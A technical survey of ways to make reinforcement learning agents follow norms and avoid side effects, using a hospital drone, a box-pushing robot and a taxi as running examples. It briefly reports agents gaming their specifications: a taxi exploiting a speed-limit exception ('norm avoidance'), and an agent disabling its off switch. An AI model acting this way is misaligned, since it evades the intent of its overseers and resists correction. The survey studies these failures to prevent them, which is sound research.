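*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) compares three methods on the hospital drone. The drone's fastest route crosses a playground, but it ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction, so even the most careful policy avoids the playground with a probability of only 0.998.

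*Line search* starts with the policy that earns the most reward and the policy most likely to avoid the playground, which a model checker can compute. It blends the two in 100 steps and keeps the blend that earns the most reward while still meeting the norm.

The other two methods start from the policy with the most reward and adjust it using two gradients, one for the reward and one for the chance of avoiding the playground. Each gradient measures how much its quantity would change if the policy took a given action slightly more often in a given state. The *average gradient* method moves the policy in the average of the two directions. The *alternating gradient* method follows the avoidance gradient while the chance of avoiding the playground is below 0.75 and the reward gradient when it is above.

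| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 0 | 142 |
| After line search | Near 1 | About 110 |
| After average gradient | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| After alternating gradient | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

(The utilities exceed the hospital's 10 points because the drone keeps earning while it stays there.)

Line search failed to improve on the careful policy it started from. As the blend shifted towards the fast policy, utility fell at first and began to recover only at about step 40. The chance of avoiding the playground dropped below 0.75 at about step 50, and no blend before then had higher utility than the careful policy.

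Averaging the gradients gave a policy that was safer than the norm required and earned less than it could have. The method also doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the threshold. For the box robot, raising q changes the value at a rate of −5 and the chance of a clean rug at a rate of +1. The average is −2, so the update would lower q and move the robot towards the rug. Rescaling the reward could fix this, but designers would then be choosing weights again.

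The alternating method earned nearly 10 per cent more than the other two and needs only one gradient per step. Its chance of avoiding the playground keeps moving above and below 0.75, so engineers should use a model checker to verify the particular policy they deploy.

The extra utility comes from deliberate violations of the norm. The drone could avoid the playground almost every time, but under the repaired policy it crosses the playground on about a quarter of flights because doing so saves time. The box robot with q = 0.75 likewise dirties the rug on purpose in one of every four deliveries. A designer may have intended the remaining 0.25 as an allowance for gusts of wind, but an optimiser will use all of it if that earns reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that stakeholders accept. Stakeholders should be willing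 to accept that risk even if the drone takes it deliberately.

Without memory, a policy that meets a norm can also perform worse than necessary. In a further test, the drone was allowed to cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint where people inspect its cargo. The policy that visited the checkpoint scored less than 40, so avoiding the playground was better. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the policy could not change after the checkpoint visit because the state did not record it. If the state had included this information, going through the checkpoint would have been the better choice.

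The drone's model has only 16 squares where the drone makes a choice, so there are only 64 action probabilities to adjust. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that most learning rates worked and that adjusting only a few of the probabilities at each step was often enough, which is encouraging for larger models.

### Training behind a shield

An agent that doesn't know the rewards in advance has to explore, and it may break the norm while exploring. Engineers can prevent this with a *shield*, a filter that blocks actions that would break a stated constraint.

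Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested shields in 24 randomly generated grid worlds of 144 squares. Each had a goal worth 10 points, ten coins worth 5 points each, and ten pits that took away 10 points and ended the run. The norm was to stay off the coins with probability above 0.75, which they chose because it conflicts with the reward. One agent explored with a shield that kept it from taking any forbidden action during training, but it updated its policy only to earn more points. Without the shield, its average probability of obeying the norm was below 0.2.

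The shield kept the agent away from the forbidden squares, but none of the policy updates took the norm into account, so the policy never learned to avoid those squares. If engineers later remove the shield to save computing time, the forbidden behaviour comes back.

A second agent had the same shield but updated its policy with alternating gradients so that it would also learn the norm. Its chance of obeying the norm without the shield rose during training. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that this chance approached 0.75, but according to the caption of their graph it levelled out below 0.70. They suggest that engineers could remove the shield from an agent trained this way. On either figure, the average agent did not obey the norm reliably enough for its shield to be removed.

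### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that already meets the norm and look for changes that earn more without breaking it. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. For each state s, compute its value and the probability x(s) of satisfying the norm from there.
3. In one state, compute for each action a the probability of satisfying the norm if the agent takes a now and then follows the current policy: $Y(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')$.
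4. Discard the actions for which Y is below the threshold. If the norm is already out of reach from this state, keep them all.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if this is an improvement, and go on to the next state. Stop when a full round changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that this process ends at a *local optimum*, a policy that no change in a single state can improve without breaking the norm. It must stop because there are finitely many policies and each switch raises the value. It may miss a much better policy if reaching that policy takes changes in two states at once.

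The algorithm found the best policy in one experiment but missed a better one in another. In a model with four states, the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4. The policy's value rose from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible, and the probability of reaching that state rose from 0.44 to 1. In a model with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although one worth 78.71 also met the norm.

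To escape such dead ends, the algorithm can sometimes pick a permitted action at random, even if it lowers the value. In one run on the six-state model, with a norm about reaching a goal without entering a hazard, the value dipped from 149.71 to 149.53 before it rose to the maximum of 168.42. But even with the best setting for that norm, only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy, which is a weak result for a model small enough for a computer to try every policy. Random choices will find the best policy given unlimited time, but Makarova and Abbas admit that this is little more than brute force.

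### Does the threshold have to hold in every state?

Step 4 can be stricter than the norm requires, because it applies the threshold in each state separately, while the norm concerns the whole run from the starting state. Suppose the wind pushes the drone to the edge of the playground on one flight in ten, and the other flights never come near it. From the edge, a short route to the hospital avoids the playground with probability 0.6 and a long route with probability 0.9. If the drone takes the short route, its overall chance of avoiding the playground is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, which is above the threshold of 0.75. The algorithm still rules out the short route, because 0.6 is below the threshold.

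Parents might prefer the stricter version, because they want a drone to be careful when it is close to their children, however well its other flights went. But that is a different norm, and somebody should state it openly instead of leaving it to a step in an algorithm.

The same test can also be too lenient. Suppose a gust at take-off carries the drone over the playground on one flight in five, whatever it does. On the other flights, it reaches a junction with a slow route that always avoids the playground and a fast one that avoids it with probability 0.8. Taking the slow route gives an overall chance of 0.8 of avoiding the playground, which meets the norm. The fast route passes the test at the junction because 0.8 is above the required 0.75, but it lowers the overall chance to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The proof assumes that any action that passes the test keeps the whole policy within the norm,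 which is false here. Engineers could correct both errors by recomputing the probability from the starting state after each proposed switch and rejecting the switch if the result is below 0.75.

Step 4 also permits every action in states where the norm has already been violated. While the drone is over the playground, it may do whatever earns the most reward, so it needs a separate contrary-to-duty norm that requires it to leave.

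### Giving up some of the task

For mild side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first. The agent may give up a fixed amount of task value, the slack δ, and uses it to reduce side effects as far as possible. If $N^{\pi}$ is the total penalty that policy π is expected to collect under the learned penalty function, the method has two steps:

$$\Pi_\delta=\{\pi : V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\le\delta\},\qquad \pi_\delta\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\delta}N^{\pi}(s_0).$$

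The first step keeps every policy whose task value is within a slack δ of the best possible value $V^{*}$. The second step picks the policy with the smallest penalty among these. The method is called *lexicographic* because it ranks the objectives and uses the second only to choose among policies that do well enough on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the method to any number of objectives, each with its own slack except the last.

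Suppose the box robot also has a third route, which crosses only a corner of the rug.

| Route | Length in squares | Task value | Penalty | The robot takes it if the slack is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 4 | 15 | 10 | Below 2.5 |
| Across a corner | 6 | 12.5 | 5 | At least 2.5 but below 5 |
| Around the rug | 8 | 10 | 0 | 5 or more |

The owner only has to say how much delay she will accept, not how many pushes a clean rug is worth. She can set this limit in everyday terms, such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest", an example from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The method also works when every route does some damage, since the robot then chooses the least harmful route within that limit.

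The slack has to be a total for the whole delivery. If a planner lets the robot give up the full amount again in each state, the losses can add up to more than the owner agreed to. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier researchers who found that ignoring the bounds on slack removes the theoretical guarantee but can still produce a useful algorithm.

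Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the task has priority. If the cleanest route is 6 units worse for the task and the slack is 5, the robot will cross at least a corner of the rug. The same rule could put children at risk if applied to the drone. Meeting the norm lowered the drone's utility from 142 to just under 120, so with a slack of 15 it would probably cross the playground more often than the norm allows while still following its specification.

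*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) reverses the ranking and puts safety first, so even a tiny gain in safety outweighs any gain in reward. In its example, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a grid to move in the safer direction.

The slack method and constrained maximisation are closer than they look. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a proof that a constrained MDP, in which the agent has to keep a second expected total within a limit, can become a series of lexicographic problems with slack. An efficient solver for the one would therefore solve the other. (The drone's problem is slightly different, because it limits the probability of an event and not a discounted total.)

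### Penalties that remember the past

Makarova and Abbas objected to penalties partly because a reward usually can't depend on the past. A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, removes this limit. For each norm, a small automaton tracks the agent's history and detects events relevant to the norm. The automaton's current state becomes part of the agent's state, so the reward can depend on those past events.

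The original version, from 2019, rewarded the agent for satisfying each rule, which works badly for conditional norms. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car also satisfies this rule when nobody is there, so it could collect the reward on an empty road and might prolong its journey to collect more. The researchers found situations in which, whatever rewards they chose, an agent either ignored the norms or delayed its task in this way.

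*Normative* restraining bolts therefore punish violations and pay nothing for compliance:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\sum_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the agent breaks norm } i].$$

Here R is the task reward and $r_i$ is the penalty for breaking norm i. At first, designers still had to find these penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, then showed how to calculate them from a ranking of the norms. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several rewards at once. They prove that an agent that learns the best policy under these penalties breaks the highest-ranked norm as little as possible, then the next, and so on, with the task as its lowest priority. Violations in the distant future count for less.

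The test agent is a merchant who collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Its more important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its less important one is to avoid dangerous areas. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out, because every route to the market passed through a dangerous area. With both norms, it crossed one dangerous area but avoided another, even though crossing the other would have led to more resources.

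The calculated penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though being on time is the more important norm. This is probably because the merchant also earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while dangerous areas lie on the way to valuable resources. A designer who set penalties by importance would probably have got these two wrong.

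Contrary-to-duty norms are easy to add because each norm has its own penalty. In another test, a norm required a merchant to give up its goods if it was attacked in a dangerous area. When the experimenters forced the merchant into one dangerous area, it gave up its goods and still avoided the other. Engineers can also suspend or restore a norm that the agent has already learned, sometimes after recalculating the penalties. But calculating the penalties for the two norms about the market and danger took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

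### When obeying the norm means staying in the garage

An agent that ranks norms strictly above its task can end up abandoning the task. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk, the car never leaves the garage if staying there carries none.

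They relax the ranking by scoring each policy on its task reward and on how well it obeys each norm, with more weight for more important norms. A policy can then break an important norm slightly more often if that greatly improves compliance with another. A search program trains agents with different penalties and keeps the penalties that produce the best score. The method can then work with deep neural networks on problems too large for the exact calculation, but it lacks that calculation's guarantee.

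One test of this approach used the arcade game Pac-Man. Agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while agents under a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts ate fewer than 0.01. The agents under the norm also won slightly more games, but their scores were more than 40 per cent lower because ghosts are worth many points.

Next the researchers added a conflicting, more important norm that required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The best policy was then to eat exactly one. Agents trained with the learning algorithm PPO ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game and missed the deadline in under 4 per cent of games. With the same norms and the same way of choosing penalties, agents trained with DQN, another standard algorithm, missed it in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent.

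The search is also slow. For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of penalties and trained five agents per combination. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a set of norms whose runs all took that long would need about 2,500 hours on one core.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

All these methods need somebody to say when a norm applies. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), software models of the stakeholders argue about when it does. In the paper's analogy, the learning agent is Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a judge is his adviser, Jiminy Cricket.

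Suppose a taxi stops on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's model produces the argument that taxis are an exception. The law enforcement model produces the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. This defeats the exception, so the norm stands and the judge reports a violation. A taxi in service could have stopped if there had been no parking space nearby and the road had not been high-speed.

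For each action, the agent learns how much reward and how many violations to expect from then on. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting at the roadside in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
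| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. Scoring violations separately from reward means that no amount of reward can outweigh a violation.

Alcaraz also offers a less strict version that tolerates some violations. With a tolerance of 0.3, an agent would prefer an action with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15 to one with no violations and a reward of 10. This is the reverse of slack, because the agent gives up some compliance to do better at the task. The tolerance applies to each decision, so small breaches could add up over a long trip.

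On a grid of 100 squares with three norms, the strict agent learned to avoid violations and scored 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, it found a way around the speed limit, which had an exception for customers who were running late. The taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger, and then it was allowed to drive fast. This broke no rule, and Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance*.

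Engineers can remove the stakeholders' models after training, which keeps the company's information private, and reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. An operator can also switch some norms on or off while the agent is in service. But the agent can't follow a norm it has never trained with, so adding a new one requires further training.

Alcaraz argues that Makarova and Abbas's algorithm is unrealistic for large environments, because it has to store the probability of every transition, and that it doesn't handle conflicting norms. The Pinocchio agent avoids the first problem by learning from experience, and counting violations lets it choose when every action violates a norm. However, there is no proof that its final policy meets a given threshold, and Alcaraz lists formal guarantees as future work.

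### Which method suits which norm?

Slack suits the clean rug example because the harm is mild and the owner bears both the dirt and the delay. She can decide how much dirt to accept for a shorter delay.

The playground needs a constraint, because the people at risk gain nothing from a faster delivery. Engineers should set the threshold close to the best the drone can achieve, check the final policy from the starting state, and keep a shield in place during service. These steps require a reliable model of the wind and the city. Without one, engineers can train the drone with penalties, but they will have to use test flights to estimate how often it crosses the playground.

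The rule about the sleeping baby starts and ends with events, and it may need a follow-up duty, such as stopping at once if the baby wakes. Restraining bolts suit this rule because the automaton can track what has happened. The owner can later suspend the rule without retraining the robot, for example while the baby is at its grandparents' house.

The difficulty in the school zone is deciding when an exception applies, such as one for a car carrying an injured passenger. Passengers, parents and the police could each contribute arguments to a judge of the kind Alcaraz describes. Before deployment, engineers would have to check whether cars create the conditions for an exception themselves, as the taxi did by waiting for evening.

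## How can a repair avoid causing new side effects?

A policy that meets a new norm can still cause new side effects. Engineers may attach a penalty to the wrong feature, or add a norm that conflicts with an old one. The agent may move the harm to something its model leaves out, and several repaired agents may cause harm together.

### One household, four bad repairs

In a hypothetical household, the owner complains that her box-pushing robot dirties the rug, and engineers train a penalty function on her complaints. The rug is the only pale surface in the examples, so the function penalizes pale floors. The robot now avoids the pale tiles by the kitchen door, and when the owner buys a dark rug, the robot pushes boxes across it.

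Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a similar mistake in an imaginary chemical plant. An agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste, whether that waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. The agent may therefore choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or may still release toxic waste.

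Next the engineers correct the feature and turn the penalty into a rule that no box may touch a rug. The house rules already forbid pushing boxes past the baby's room during naps and require frozen food to reach the kitchen within fifteen minutes. The robot can follow any two of these three rules together, but all three leave it no permitted option when a frozen delivery arrives at nap time.

To get the food through, the engineers open a third route, which crosses the study. The robot's model doesn't include the study's soft wooden floor, and the boxes scratch it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a similar result in simulation. A box-pushing agent stopped taking the actions a person had rejected but did about as much damage as before, because its replacement actions could be just as bad or worse. The damage fell when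 the agent also learned to predict which other actions the person would reject.

Finally, the owner buys a second robot with the same software. One robot carrying a large box leaves room for people to pass through the study, but two block the way. Testing one robot at a time would not reveal this problem. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) gives a similar example, in which warehouse robots block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once.

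### Changing as little as possible

Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer adding a penalty to redesigning the reward. A penalty leaves the task reward unchanged, but it can change the agent's behaviour. The box robot was originally tested pushing boxes over the rug, but after the repair the robot works in the corridor outside the baby's room. The old tests still show that it can push a box, but they don't cover that corridor. Engineers therefore have to test at least any states that the new policy visits but the old one did not.

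The size of the penalty determines how much other behavior a repair changes. Suppose the penalty applies to every mat in the house, and the robot also pushes laundry across a bath mat. Going around that mat is 16 squares longer, which takes 20 extra pushes at 1.25 pushes per square. A penalty equal to 6 pushes per crossing changes only the route over the rug, but a penalty of 50 also sends the robot around the bath mat.

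A change can also be too small. With a penalty of 5.1, the robot avoids the rug only while its pushes succeed about as often as they did at first. If its wheels wear and it learns that pushes now succeed with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the four extra squares take an average of 4/0.7 = 5.7 pushes, and the robot goes back to crossing the rug. A penalty of 6 works until the probability falls to two thirds. Engineers should therefore choose the smallest change that works across the whole range of conditions they expect.

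Even a small change can break an earlier norm. Software engineers call this a *regression*, a fault in something that used to work. To catch regressions, engineers can store every earlier norm as a formula and run a model checker on all of them after each revision. At the speed of the cartpole checks, checking a hundred norms would take about forty minutes. This would find the conflict at nap time if the model included frozen deliveries and naps, but it would not find the scratches in the study, because the model contains nothing that a box could scratch.

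An agent may also break a norm despite the check, so engineers need to know how quickly the system recovers. *A Normative Approach for Resilient Multiagent Systems* presents ReNo, a framework that models norms together with the actions agents can take. It computes how likely the system is to meet a requirement, or to recover from a failure within a given time. The box robot's owner might accept an occasional dirty rug if somebody is very likely to clean it within an hour.

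### Penalizing large changes of any kind

Norms cover only the harms that somebody has named. An *impact measure* is a penalty for changing the world too much, whatever the change is. Lindner and colleagues explain the assumption behind it, which is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to be unwelcome. Most proposals have the form

$$R'(s_t)=R(s_t)-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t).$$

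Here $b_t$ is the *baseline*, a state to compare the present one with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) argues that this is the right approach when an agent can learn its true objective only after a delay. Refinement often involves such a delay. The owner may not complain until the evening, but if the robot has done nothing irreversible by then, it can still do what she wanted.

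**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible states an agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$\rho(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps that policy π needs and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states S:

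$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(\rho(b_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of the way to reach its goal and could not restore the starting state whichever way it pushed. It took the short route and wedged the box in a corner under the simpler measure, but pushed the box to the side under relative reachability, because a box stuck in a corner rules out more future states. Calculating relative reachability exactly involves every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grid worlds.

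**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Designers supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could still expect if it took action a now and pursued that goal afterwards. The agent compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

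$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the box robot has three auxiliary goals with the invented values below. To keep the arithmetic short, each route counts as a single action. The route over the rug is worth 15, and the route around it is worth 10.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after waiting | After crossing the rug | After going around |
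|---|---|---|---|
| Have a clean rug | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Return the box to the hall | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Reach the charger | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Total change compared with waiting | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The values after waiting add up to 24, so crossing the rug scores 15 − 11λ/24 and going around scores 10 − 2λ/24. With λ = 24, the scores are 4 and 8, so the robot goes around. It does so for any λ between about 13 and 120. At lower values it crosses the rug, and at higher values it waits forever.

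If the robot's states don't record dirt, no auxiliary goal can depend on it, and the first row disappears. Crossing the rug then changes the total by 1 and going around changes it by 2. Crossing the rug therefore gets the smaller penalty however large λ is, and raising λ far enough only makes the robot stop working altogether.

In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But when the weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could achieve nothing else. The fraction in the formula was then 1, so the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

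The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. When the researchers penalized only losses, the agent disabled its off switch, because staying on doesn't reduce its ability to do anything. But penalizing gains also discourages welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, where the penalty gives the agent a reason not to use it.

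**Future tasks.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. They give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do it:

$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right].$$

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s. The state s′ is the one the world would be in if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. β is a weight, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

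The maximum in the exponent stops the agent from protecting options that would have disappeared anyway. If a task would take 3 steps from s and 5 from s′, the agent gets credit for 5. If the task would have become impossible by default, the agent gets no credit for keeping it possible. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the extra reward gives the agent no reason to interfere when nothing in the world is random, but their proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events.

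In four small test worlds, an agent that calculated this reward exactly caused no side effects and didn't interfere with other people. An agent rewarded for reversibility did badly whenever the task itself required an irreversible action. A world with three boxes was too large for the exact calculation, so a neural network approximated the reward. There, the agent misplaced an average of 1.04 boxes per run, compared with all three when it had no extra reward.

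### What should the agent compare the world with?

Each of the usual baselines has a known failure.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt, so a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
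| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

With the first baseline, the box robot might stop its owner from unpacking a delivery. With the second, it might push the box back to the hall after collecting its reward.

In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation passed the tests with the sushi, the vase on the belt and the box when they used the stepwise baseline. The open-door example comes from later work on future tasks. To account for delayed effects, an agent with the stepwise baseline predicts what would happen if it took no further action. It is therefore penalized for the predicted breakage of the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

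Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes the underlying trade-off. People want an agent to undo harmful effects it has set in motion, but not to undo the task it completed. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The box robot would then lose reward if it took the box back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no single finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

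Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee over the passengers would not count as a side effect when compared with that crash. Designers could choose a better default, such as following the road, but they would then need a different default for each kind of job.

### How impact measures have fared

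The largest early test used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Its worlds have billions of possible states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove patterns and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells that the task reward ignored. Their method was attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

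| Task | Side effects compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results are encouraging, since nobody told the agents that green cells mattered. But the benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the agents' behavior was still sensitive to the weight λ. When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. Lowering λ until the agent starts to work isn't a safe way to find the right value. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

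In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner acknowledges two kinds of harm that such measures miss. Some harms depend on human values, such as whether running over cats is worse than running over pigeons. Others, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, happen too far away to affect what the agent could achieve. Both limits also apply in households. For example, these measures would miss a noise that wakes the baby, because it takes away none of the robot's options.

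In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the same form of penalty to language-model agents and adjust λ after each observed outcome. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit, provided that sufficiently cautious behaviour is safe.

For a household robot, an impact measure seems most useful as a supplement to norms. It can discourage harm that nobody listed, if the robot's model represents what the harm changes, but it cannot replace the owner's complaint.

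### Changing the room instead of the robot

The owner can also solve the problem by covering the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this *environment shaping* and describe a procedure for it:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the owner a few sample routes.
2. She estimates the damage. If it is above her tolerance, she chooses the change to the room with the highest net benefit.
3. The robot plans again for the changed room.
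4. If it can no longer do its task within the agreed slack, or the damage has not fallen, she undoes the change and tries another.

The net benefit of a change ω is the reduction in damage minus the cost:

$$U(\omega)=N_{before}-N_{after}-C(\omega).$$

Suppose the rug covers ten squares and the robot's usual route does 10 points of damage. In the researchers' simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. The net benefit is 8 for the sheet and 6 for removal, so the owner lays a sheet.

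The robot's policy doesn't depend on whether a sheet covers the rug, so the robot keeps its short route and the tests of that route still apply. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change *policy-preserving*. In the invented household, covering the rug also keeps boxes away from the baby's room and the study floor. Blocking off the rug would not be policy-preserving, because the robot would have to find another route.

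In simulation, five sample routes were enough to find a policy-preserving change that prevented the damage, even where the robot could not have avoided the damage on its own. Considering three sufficiently different changes worked about as well as considering all 24 that the researchers offered, and it halved the number that the simulated owner had to try.

The researchers also surveyed people online and analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. For the robot, about 74 per cent of respondents would lay a protective sheet, and 64 per cent of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5 per cent would install a sensor that slows it at potholes, and 62 per cent of those would pay $50 for the sensor. The questions were hypothetical, but laying a sheet is easier for most owners than editing a reward function.

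The Atlanta resident who put a children-at-play sign in the road was also shaping the environment. Under the procedure, the eight taxis stuck at the entrance would have been a reason to remove the sign. The procedure assumes that side effects are mild and that there is a list of possible changes, but it leaves open who may make them. Changing a public street, unlike covering one's own rug, affects people who never chose to live with the machines.

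### Which robot should change?

When several robots cause harm together, engineers have to decide which of them should behave differently. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's algorithm, RECON, divides the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it alone. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share $B_i$ is

$$b_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{max}+P-P_i^{min}\right),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,P.$$

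P is the current joint penalty, and $P_{max}$ is the largest possible one. $P_i^{min}$ is the lowest penalty robot i could have achieved by changing only what contributes to the harm, such as the size of its box.

Suppose two robots block the study, with P = 6 and $P_{max}$ = 10. The first carries a large box, and the penalty would have been 2 if it had carried a small one. The second already carries a small box and could not have lowered the penalty. Then $b_1$ is 7 and $b_2$ is 5, so the robots' shares are 3.5 and 2.5. The second robot still gets some of the blame, although it could do nothing. Each robot then plans again, putting its task first and using its share as a penalty.

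Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method on two small wheeled robots making deliveries on a floor plan where they could not avoid all harm.

| Method | Share of harmful states |
|---|---|
| No repair | 40.33% |
| An earlier way of sharing blame | 38.86% |
| A reward for being considerate | 46.83% |
| RECON with predictions for new situations | 10.33% |

The considerate reward increased the side effects it was meant to reduce, although the test involved only two robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that when there are few robots, the joint penalty is small and each robot becomes less careful.

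In simulations with 25 robots, RECON greatly reduced the harm while changing only some of them. With 100 robots, the basic version took between 4 minutes and almost three and a half hours, depending on the task. RECON needs a monitor that can already identify harmful combinations of actions. For example, it can work out which robot should leave the study, but only after the monitor detects that people can't get through.

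### What a formal guarantee covers

A model checker's proof holds only for the model, so its guarantee may not hold in the house if the model's numbers are slightly wrong. On the route around the rug, the box arrives within 12 pushes with probability 0.927, which satisfies a norm that requires 0.9. If pushes succeed with probability 0.78 instead of 0.8, the probability of arriving in time falls to 0.898, which breaks the norm. Engineers can guard against this by checking the policy for a range of plausible values and leaving a margin. They can't do this for a feature missing from the model, such as the study floor, because the model has no value for them to vary.

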